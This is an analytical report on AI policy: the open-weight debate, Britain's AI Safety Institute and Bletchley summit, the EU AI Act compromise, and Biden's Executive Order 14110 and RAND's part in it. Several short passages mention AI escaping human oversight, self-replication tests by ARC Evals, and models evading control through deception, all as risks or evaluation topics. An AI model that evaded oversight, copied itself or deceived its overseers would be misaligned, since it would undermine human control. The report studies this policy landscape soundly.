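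The letter conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main reply was that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly strong models. It also asked for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and for targeted legal remedies against improper distillation instead of limits on the technique.

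Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

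Amodei disagreed with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix a flaw, though only if they find it before attackers do and users install the fix.

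Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight AI even though it would have helped his company, which is evidence against the charge. But mandatory tests would be harder on open developers, who have to find every serious problem before release.

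Anthropic had also used something like the marginal-risk argument a month earlier. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to The Next Web, the company objected that the capability that prompted the order was already widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

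### The exemption for American open models

The White House presented its testing framework to AI companies on 4 August, 11 days after the industry letter. It asked companies to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt. The tests were voluntary, though executives thought refusing would be risky. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

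This is nearly the opposite of what the safety argument supports. A company can withdraw a closed model if testers later find a serious problem, but the framework calls for early tests only of closed models. The exemption may make sense while American open models are less capable. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American reports, said an exempt model might still face review if its abilities improved sharply. But the review wouldn't do much good unless officials noticed the improvement before release.

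In *Open letters about AI development*, Simon Willison (2026) read the industry letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limits. The timing fits, since Ramkumar reported that officials had completed the framework only in the preceding days. But the administration had favoured open models for a year, so it might have exempted them without the letter. The administration's support also had limits. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out that a White House list of 15 critical technologies, published later in August, left out open-weight AI.

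By October, a wave of serious software vulnerabilities had prompted Lambert, a specialist in open models, to reconsider his views. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to fix the flaws. To establish that open models add marginal risk, researchers would need to find attacks that closed models and older tools could not have supported, since a rise in vulnerabilities alone does not show that open models are to blame.

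### Did a defensive campaign need less preparation?

Open-source advocates probably needed less preparation than supporters of licensing, at least in Washington. Supporters of licensing had to define a frontier model, choose an agency to run the scheme and find a majority in a divided Congress. Open-source advocates could win if any of those steps failed. Congress never voted on a federal licensing bill, so nobody knows whether they could have defeated one that otherwise had enough support to pass.

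The advocates were also promoting an idea that officials already accepted. Open-source software had been widely used for decades, and NTIA described its recommendations as part of a long American tradition of supporting broad access to digital technology. In Kingdon's terms, others had done much of the softening years earlier. The coalition could therefore publish its main statement the day after Biden's order and still have time to influence the consultation that the order required.

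The marginal risk argument was the main exception, because it required careful analysis. It gave officials a reason to wait without having to trust Meta or dismiss the danger. Rules were harder to stop where politicians were already close to adopting them, as in Brussels or with California's SB 1047.

The marginal-risk argument is less useful against restrictions that aren't meant to prevent misuse, such as those intended to punish a Chinese company for theft or keep American businesses from depending on it. The coalition would also need a different argument if tests showed that an unreleased open model was much more dangerous than anything already available. Neither Mozilla's 2023 statement nor the 2026 letter includes a plan for that case.

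## Why did the contest end differently in London and Brussels?

Britain's prime minister could create an AI institution without passing a law, so safety advocates who persuaded a few people around him got much of what they wanted within months. The European Union had been negotiating an AI law since 2021, which gave every coalition a text to amend. By late 2026, Britain had a respected body for testing AI but no law requiring companies to cooperate with it. The EU had binding rules for advanced models, although France, Germany and Italy had tried to make them voluntary.

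### The Taskforce and Downing Street

In spring 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers later told Parliament that the taskforce's original aim was to help the country adopt safe AI. In June the government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, compared the taskforce to the country's Covid vaccine taskforce and emphasised safety research. By 7 September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its mission was to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

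Hogarth's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) shows how little AI expertise the government had when he arrived. The science and technology department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's researchers had more than 50 years' combined experience. Some had worked at Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at three safety groups, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. The Taskforce's outside partners included RAND's Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the licensing plan in Congress.

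This group had unusually direct access to Rishi Sunak. Hogarth reported jointly to him and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the upcoming AI summit, was also vice-chair of the advisory board. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had recently run the prime minister's domestic private office. Sunak's support was enough to get a team funded, staffed and put in charge of testing, whereas an advocate in Washington who won over a senator still needed a majority in both chambers.

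Safety groups were also ready to do the job on offer. One partner, the nonprofit ARC Evals, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether unreleased models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. AI ethics groups mostly wanted stronger enforcement of discrimination, privacy and labour law, which a research team could not provide.

Safety advocates shared the Taskforce with people from other backgrounds. Its board included a senior doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and two outside researchers joined to develop tests of AI's social effects. But none of the first seven board members came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organisation.

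### The Bletchley agenda

Sunak announced the summit in June, soon after the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that by October he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came close to his wording by referring to "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

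CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes how precisely the British government limited the summit to the safety of the most advanced models. On the first day, participants held eight roundtables, four of them about risks. UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what those four covered:

- **Misuse:** whether frontier models could help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks.
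- **Unpredictable advances:** sudden jumps in ability as developers build larger models.
- **Loss of control:** whether very advanced AI could escape human oversight.
- **Effects on society:** crime, disrupted elections and global inequality.

Only the last was mainly about the concerns of AI ethics groups. But the discussions were more cautious than the agenda might suggest. The loss-of-control group agreed that existing models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether a model could ever substantially evade human control. It also said a pause in some frontier development might be suitable in the near term, so the Future of Life Institute's demand was at least mentioned in an official summary. Licensing was on the agenda of the roundtable for national policymakers but does not appear in its published conclusions.

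On the second day, several governments and companies endorsed cooperation on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists France, Germany, Italy and the French start-up Mistral among the participants. A week later in Brussels, the same three governments were resisting binding rules for models on behalf of Mistral and others.

Sunak then turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which by early 2024 was testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release.

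### What the summit left out

Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations and experts, including trade unions and human-rights groups, wrote to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) says they thought Sunak had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most. They objected that he was letting a few companies shape the rules for their own products. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, quoted by UNI Global Union, pointed out that AI was already influencing whom companies hired and fired.

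The AI Now Institute later cited the British case, and a Politico report on the "doomers" advising Sunak, as evidence that fear of extreme risks had often overshadowed present harms in 2023. The Bletchley agenda supports this criticism better than anything in Congress's record.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". Getting China and the United States to sign the same declaration was an achievement. But the British government did not follow the summit with a law on either kind of harm. Ana Valdivia, an academic whose reaction the University of Oxford (2023) published, thought the roundtables had shown that Britain needed AI regulation, while Sunak still considered legislation premature.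 Two weeks later, his AI minister ruled it out in the short term.

Safety advocates dominated the British agenda but did not get the licensing that many of them wanted. They did well on goals that required money, staff and the prime minister's attention, but badly on those, such as licensing, that required Parliament to act.

In November 2025, Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because AI companies were working well with the researchers who tested their models in London. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, thought his view had softened considerably. His tone had changed, but his position on legislation was much the same as in 2023, when he preferred voluntary testing to a new law even while warning about catastrophe.

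### A bill that was already moving

The European Commission's original bill of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Software for policing would face strict requirements, for example, while most other software would face few or none. The bill contained no rules for general-purpose models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how legislators added them.

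The first calls for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI came in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The presidency of the Council of member governments rotates every six months, and each presidency revised the text. Slovenia added an article exempting general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. France then proposed some duties for general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, and the Czech government wanted those systems to meet every requirement for high-risk AI.

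After ChatGPT came out, AI Now published a statement from more than 50 experts and institutions against exempting general-purpose AI. OpenAI had already been lobbying against treating it as inherently high-risk. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a new Article 28b, which imposed duties on the developers of all foundation models, whatever the level of risk.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in private talks called trilogues. On 24 October they seemed close to a deal on two tiers, with basic duties for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. On 5 November Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft that would require all developers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and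 undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted to leave this to the Commission, but the Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

### The breakdown in November

In a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy led objections to any regulation of foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven say the Parliament's representatives left a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November.

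Just over a week later, the three governments circulated a paper proposing an alternative. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, developers would publish information about their models, such as how they had tested them, and sign codes of conduct. A company that did neither would face no penalty at first, although the EU might introduce penalties later for repeated violations. They wanted the AI Act to focus on how AI is used, as the original bill had.

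They had changed position abruptly, as France had proposed duties for general-purpose systems in 2022. The two-tier plan was already a concession by the Parliament, and Axel Voss, a German member, said the Parliament could not accept the paper because even self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity.

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. The proposal kept two tiers and would initially identify models with systemic risk by the amount of computation used to train them. But it made the codes of practice non-binding and did not mention penalties.

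### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two start-ups had campaigned hard for the change. Mistral was seven months old when the talks broke down. Its part-owner and adviser, Cédric O, had called for more regulation of technology as President Macron's minister for the digital economy, a post he held until 2022. In June 2023, O helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would make Europe fall behind. In October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly criticised O for lobbying on his old portfolio.

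Germany's Aleph Alpha was just as well connected. Corporate Europe Observatory, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and wanted stricter rules, counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. It also calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. These figures show that companies had much better access than their critics, but they don't show what officials did as a result.

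Some of the group's other evidence is stronger. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked the German government to regulate applications but not models, and the government later took that position. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, wrote after a dinner with Macron that the state had announced something he had suggested a week earlier.

The governments also had their own motives. In June, Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions", and Germany was almost doubling its public spending on AI research. Neither start-up was Italian, so their campaigns do not obviously explain why Italy joined in.

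Like IBM in Washington, Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted rules for uses of AI instead of rules for models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told TIME that only rules on applications could be enforced, and only they could prevent American companies from capturing European regulation. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, feared that very large companies could cope with the Act but smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha would struggle.

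This was a reasonable objection to the Parliament's June text, which covered every foundation model. It was much weaker against the October plan, whose strictest duties would have fallen mainly on companies outside Europe. Rules on applications can burden small companies too. Verfassungsblog argued that the three governments were shifting the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to thousands of their customers.

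### The December compromise

Negotiators settled the matter in December, after about 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

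Europe's strict tier covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Open-source developers are exempt from providing the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
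|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful |
| Main duties | Assess risks, prevent illegal content, disclose copyright material | Publish information, sign codes of conduct | Documentation and copyright duties for most, testing and risk reduction for the most powerful |
| Legal force | Binding | No penalties at first | Binding, with fines |

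Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for big technology companies, because negotiators had deleted most of the Parliament's obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. It said GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold. Mensch found the final Act "perfectly manageable". Still, the three governments did not get self-regulation, and the final text was stronger than the Commission's compromise of 19 November. The duties for the top tier also closely resemble the testing and reporting that safety advocates had proposed for frontier models, though without a licence.

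In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had lobbied for Microsoft. The timing made the talk of European independence look awkward, but it doesn't show that the companies planned the deal during the negotiations.

### What a bill in progress changed

Supporters of rules for AI models in Brussels needed an amendment to the draft AI Act, while supporters of licensing in Washington needed a new law. The draft already included penalties, the Commission wanted to enforce it and Parliament wanted to pass it. Policymakers had also had time to get used to the idea of regulating general-purpose AI, a process Kingdon calls "softening up", because three Council presidencies had written versions of such rules by the end of 2022.

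Deadlock also had different consequences in Washington and Brussels. Opponents of licensing in Washington won whenever Congress did nothing, while failure to agree in Brussels could have delayed the entire Act past the June 2024 elections or killed it. France and Germany wanted lighter rules for models but had not asked to abandon the Act, and the Parliament had worked on it for more than two years. Both sides therefore had good reason to settle, which probably explains more of the compromise than any coalition's skill.

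People who had prepared very little could also influence a bill already in progress. Mistral was founded after the Commission proposed the Act, yet within eight months of its founding its objections had helped weaken the rules. The compute threshold was also a late addition. Legislators can add a new idea to an existing bill if it fits into a few clauses, even when it is too late to develop a whole law.

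Britain had no bill like the EU's AI Act. The government's white paper of March 2023 relied on existing regulators, so safety advocates had no legislation to which they could add a testing requirement. A sympathetic prime minister gave the advocates an institute faster than Brussels could have created one, but he could not give it powers over companies without legislation.

### Britain in late 2026

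The British institute outlasted Sunak's government and is now called the AI Security Institute. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). But that access still depends on companies' goodwill. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told the House of Commons in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its list of ten gaps included the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports or stop a release.

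Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, is more worried about advanced AI than Sunak sounded in 2025. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), he warned of AI systems that could improve themselves without human direction. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection from misuse. Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that dedicated AI legislation would have to wait for an international agreement.

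Britain may have a quicker way to regulate AI developers. In October, the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause passes, Britain will have regulated AI developers much as the EU did, by amending a bill already in progress.

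### The EU in late 2026

The AI Act's rules for models took effect on schedule. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Britain's institute has none of these powers. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Mistral signed the code of practice that helps companies comply, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Meta refused. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, and its AI Office has few staff for enforcement. In July, 38 worked on AI safety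 and 34 on regulation and compliance.

The EU postponed other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The table's sources are White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | Left them in force | February 2025 |
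| Duties for general-purpose models | Left them alone and expanded the AI Office's powers | August 2025 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Left most of it alone, but gave existing systems four more months to add machine-readable marks | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Added it | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | Postponed the main duties by 16 months | December 2027 |
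| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed the main duties | August 2028 |

Officially, the delay was to give businesses time to prepare, since many technical standards were unfinished. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had allowed more time without fixing the underlying problem.

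The result is almost the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy asked for in November 2023. They wanted to regulate uses and leave models to voluntary codes, but the Act's rules for models are now enforceable, while most of its rules for high-risk uses have been delayed. The delay also hurts AI ethics groups more than safety advocates. A company that trains one of the most powerful models must already assess the model's systemic risks, but a company that uses AI to reject job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the Act's main requirements for such systems.

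## Whose proposals entered Biden's executive order, and was preparation the reason?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained something for every coalition, but only some of its provisions bound private companies. Those provisions mostly reflected the concerns of AI safety advocates and national-security officials. AI ethics groups got a wider range of provisions and clearer credit for them, but mostly in the form of instructions to federal agencies. Preparation helped all three groups, though it explains the order's details better than its limits. Existing law largely determined which proposals could become duties. The order omits the strongest part of RAND's plan, a power to hold back unsafe models.

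### What the order contained

Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who worked on the order, told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2024) that Biden had directed his staff to "pull every lever" the government had. They produced eight guiding principles and a long list of tasks for agencies, most due within a year.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can impose duties on companies only where Congress has passed a law allowing it. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission are partly outside the president's control, so Biden's order only "encouraged" them to act.

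The table matches the main parts of the executive order with the coalitions whose demands they most resemble. The text comes from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

| Part of the order | What it did | Who had to act | Closest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful models (section 4.2) | Required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on very large computing clusters | Companies | AI safety advocates |
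| Cloud computing (4.2) | Directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs | Companies, once the rules were final | National-security officials |
| DNA synthesis (4.4) | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material | Recipients of federal research money | AI safety advocates |
| Open weights (4.6) | Ordered a public consultation and a report, with no restriction | Commerce Department | Open-source advocates |
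| Innovation (5.1–5.2) | Eased visas for AI experts, started a pilot of shared computing for researchers and funded new institutes | Agencies | Frontier developers and national-security officials |
| Competition (5.3) | Told agencies to promote competition in AI | Agencies | AI ethics groups |
| Workers (6) | Ordered best practices for employers and guidance on paying workers whom AI monitors | Labor Department | AI ethics groups |
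| Civil rights (7) | Ordered guidance on tenant screening, hiring by federal contractors and public benefits, and a report on criminal justice | Agencies | AI ethics groups |
| Government's own AI (10) | Ordered minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety | Agencies | AI ethics groups |

Triolo and Perera (2023), writing for a consultancy in *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*, said national security was at the heart of the order. Ben Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, told CSIS that it contained "some national security, but not a ton". Buchanan is right about the order's range of subjects, which runs from hospitals to housing, but Triolo and Perera's description fits the parts that companies had to obey. They noted that only a handful of large American companies were building models powerful enough to fall under the order's reporting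 requirement.

### Four tests of preparation

Resemblance alone proves little, so four questions help to show whether preparation mattered:

- **Text:** Had someone written the proposal down before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022?
- **Wording:** Does the order use the same definitions, numbers or requirements?
- **Carrier:** Is there an identifiable person who took the proposal into the White House?
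- **Rival:** Did a competing group with similar access fail because it had no text to offer?

| Provision | Text before the window | Matching wording | Known carrier | Rival that failed for want of a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on powerful models | None in public, though proposals circulated from April 2023 | Close on the threshold, weaker on the duties | RAND staff | None found |
| Reports by cloud companies | Yes, an executive order of January 2021 | Yes | None needed, as it was already federal policy | None found |
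| DNA synthesis | Yes, voluntary federal guidance | Partial | Probably RAND staff | None found |
| Open-weights study | None found | No text to compare | None found | None, and open-source advocates did well without a text |
| Shared computing for researchers | Yes, in draft, from a federal task force | Yes | The task force | None found |
| Competition | Yes, Biden's earlier competition policy | General | White House officials | None found |
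| Workers | Partly, in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Weak | None found | None found |
| Civil rights and the government's own AI | Yes, the Blueprint | Yes, and the order names it | White House officials | None found |

The safeguards for the government's own AI have the best-documented origin in the order. Agencies had to adopt practices that the order describes as "derived from" the Blueprint and the risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. These included consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination, telling people when AI was in use and letting them appeal to a human. Kelly said all eight of the order's principles came directly from the Blueprint and similar documents. Buchanan told CSIS that the order made much of the Blueprint's vision more concrete, though narrower in scope, and he credited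 Alondra Nelson's team.

The White House had published the Blueprint itself, so no outside group needed to bring it there. Its influence continued after some of its authors had left government, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who was back at Brown University by March 2023, nearly eight months before Biden signed the order. But the order was much narrower in scope. The Blueprint was meant for any automated system that could seriously affect people's rights, whereas the order's minimum safeguards applied only to federal agencies and exempted national-security systems.

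The worker provisions were weaker than officials made them sound. Kelly said they had "real teeth" because agencies would look for ways to make the Labor Department's best practices a condition of some federal funding. The order only required agencies to "consider" encouraging employers to adopt the practices, where appropriate. AI Now had asked for baseline protections and bans on some kinds of workplace surveillance.

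The order warned that dominant firms could use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against smaller rivals. AI Now had made a very similar argument in April 2023. But Kelly traced the provision to the competition policy Biden adopted in 2021, so the White House may not have needed persuading.

The rules for cloud companies came from an order Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Executive Order 13984 dealt with foreign hackers who rented computing power from American companies. Biden's order reused its definitions and the national emergency on which it rested, and extended the policy to foreigners training large AI models. The chip export controls were a year old by then, and the cloud rules covered an obvious gap in them, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips might still rent them.

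Officials could also draw on other texts. In May 2023, CNAS (2023) listed what the administration already had, including a task force's plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to data and computing power. The order directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot consistent with the task force's recommendations, so the plan became a government programme with very little alteration.

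The open-weights study is the main counterexample. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks, and left developers free to publish their models. Mozilla's joint statement came out too late to influence it. Officials who are unsure what to do can order a study, so a coalition content with the status quo may not need to prepare a proposal.

Comparing rival groups produced the least evidence. Several groups had similar opportunities to speak to Congress. *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023) lists three witnesses for 8 March 2023: RAND president Jason Matheny, Venkatasubramanian, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Some ideas from both RAND's written proposals and the Blueprint appeared in the order. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) shows that Jeff Alstott testified in September beside CSET's Dewey Murdick and Gregory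 Allen of CSIS, who were not really his opponents.

The Future of Life Institute defined its proposed pause loosely, but a precise definition would not have given any agency the power to impose it. The pause is therefore not a clear example of a proposal that failed for lack of a text. Without a clearer case, nobody can say that having a text determined which proposals succeeded.

### How the reporting duty worked

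The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if it had safeguards against these uses. Anderljung and colleagues had used similar examples in July.

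The Commerce Department was supposed to turn this definition into precise technical conditions. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

A company that was building such a model, or showed an intent to build one, had to tell the government three things:

- **Training:** what it was doing or planning, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
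- **Weights:** who owned and held the trained parameters, and how the company secured them.
- **Tests:** how the model had performed when testers tried to find dangerous capabilities, and what the company had done about the results.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

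The order cited the Defense Production Act as its legal authority. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that criticised the order, described the act as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The act allows the government to demand information from industry. Buchanan explained to the Washington AI Network (2024) that the Commerce Department exercised this power through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also written the chip controls.

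Buchanan stressed that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". A company could report that its model had failed a test for biological weapons and then release it anyway. The report would have alerted the government, which might have pressured the company or looked for another law to use.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Before joining RAND, Alstott worked on technology policy at the White House, first in the science office and then at the National Security Council. On 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order, he gave senators six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). A year later Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six". His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) supports this with a footnote that cites the two documents but does not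 compare them.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters should report them, keep them secure and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Required reports on clusters. Proposed identity checks and reports for foreign customers only. Set no security standard for clusters | Partly |
| 2. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations should have to protect them from theft | Used the same threshold, but required developers only to describe their security | As disclosure only |
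| 3. Independent assessors should examine these models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Required companies to report test results. Created no independent assessment and no power to hold a model back | Mostly not |
| 4. A legal safe harbour should let companies and officials share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour. The closest provision is a programme for recording errors by AI in healthcare | No |
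| 5. Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, should have to know their customers | Encouraged customer screening, and made buying from participating suppliers a condition of federal research funding | Partly |
| 6. Suppliers should have to screen any synthetic sequence above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | Ordered common screening methods, with the same funding condition and no set length | Partly |

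Cruz's claim is therefore only loosely true. The order dealt with most of the subjects on Alstott's list but adopted none of his six recommendations in full. It left out almost all of the most demanding one, independent assessments, which Alstott had compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Because the agency can refuse permission for a launch, a similar review for AI would have been close to a licence.

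The order also set a higher threshold than Alstott had suggested. Alstott would have counted a cluster as large if it had more than 10,000 advanced chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chips at the time, could perform roughly 10¹⁹ standard 16-bit operations a second. The order's threshold was about ten times that, or about five times the chips' faster 8-bit rate, so it would have missed many of the clusters Alstott wanted to cover.

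The order's 10²⁶ threshold for models exactly matches the one in Alstott's testimony, but Anderljung and colleagues had published the same figure as an example two months before he testified. The figure may have come from RAND, from their paper, or from a conversation among the fairly small group of people thinking about compute thresholds that summer. The order's lower threshold for biological models does not appear in Alstott's testimony.

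### RAND's part in the drafting

The involvement of RAND's staff is better evidence of its influence than the order's wording. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty and the rules on DNA synthesis. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts come from Cruz's summary of Politico's article, and Cruz thought the spokesperson was trying to minimise RAND's role.

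The two descriptions may be compatible, since an outside expert can send the White House several pages of proposed text and officials can then rewrite most of it. The dispute is about how much of the text survived. Only the drafts could settle that, and Cruz's letter contains none. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail, name everyone who had worked on the order, and provide a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

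Cruz's letter is an unreliable source on the order. He wrote that it let officials monitor all companies "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but the requirement covered only the most powerful models. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its main funders were Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Much of the letter accuses the administration of planning to censor Americans through AI and presents section 4 as part of that plan. His account of Politico's reporting may still be accurate, but his claim about the six recommendations shows why it needs checking.

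Alstott's testimony may also have followed the drafting instead of inspiring it. If RAND was already helping the White House in September, he could have been recommending what he had already seen or written. His licensing plan of April 2023 would be better to compare with the order because it came earlier, but he circulated it privately.

Even so, it is clearer who carried the reporting duty into the order than it is for any other idea that came from outside the government. RAND employed people who knew the subject, had worked in the White House and could write text that officials could use. There is less evidence of an earlier text, since the public proposals came after ChatGPT. RAND had its writers ready well before it had published any work on this particular rule.

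### What the law allowed

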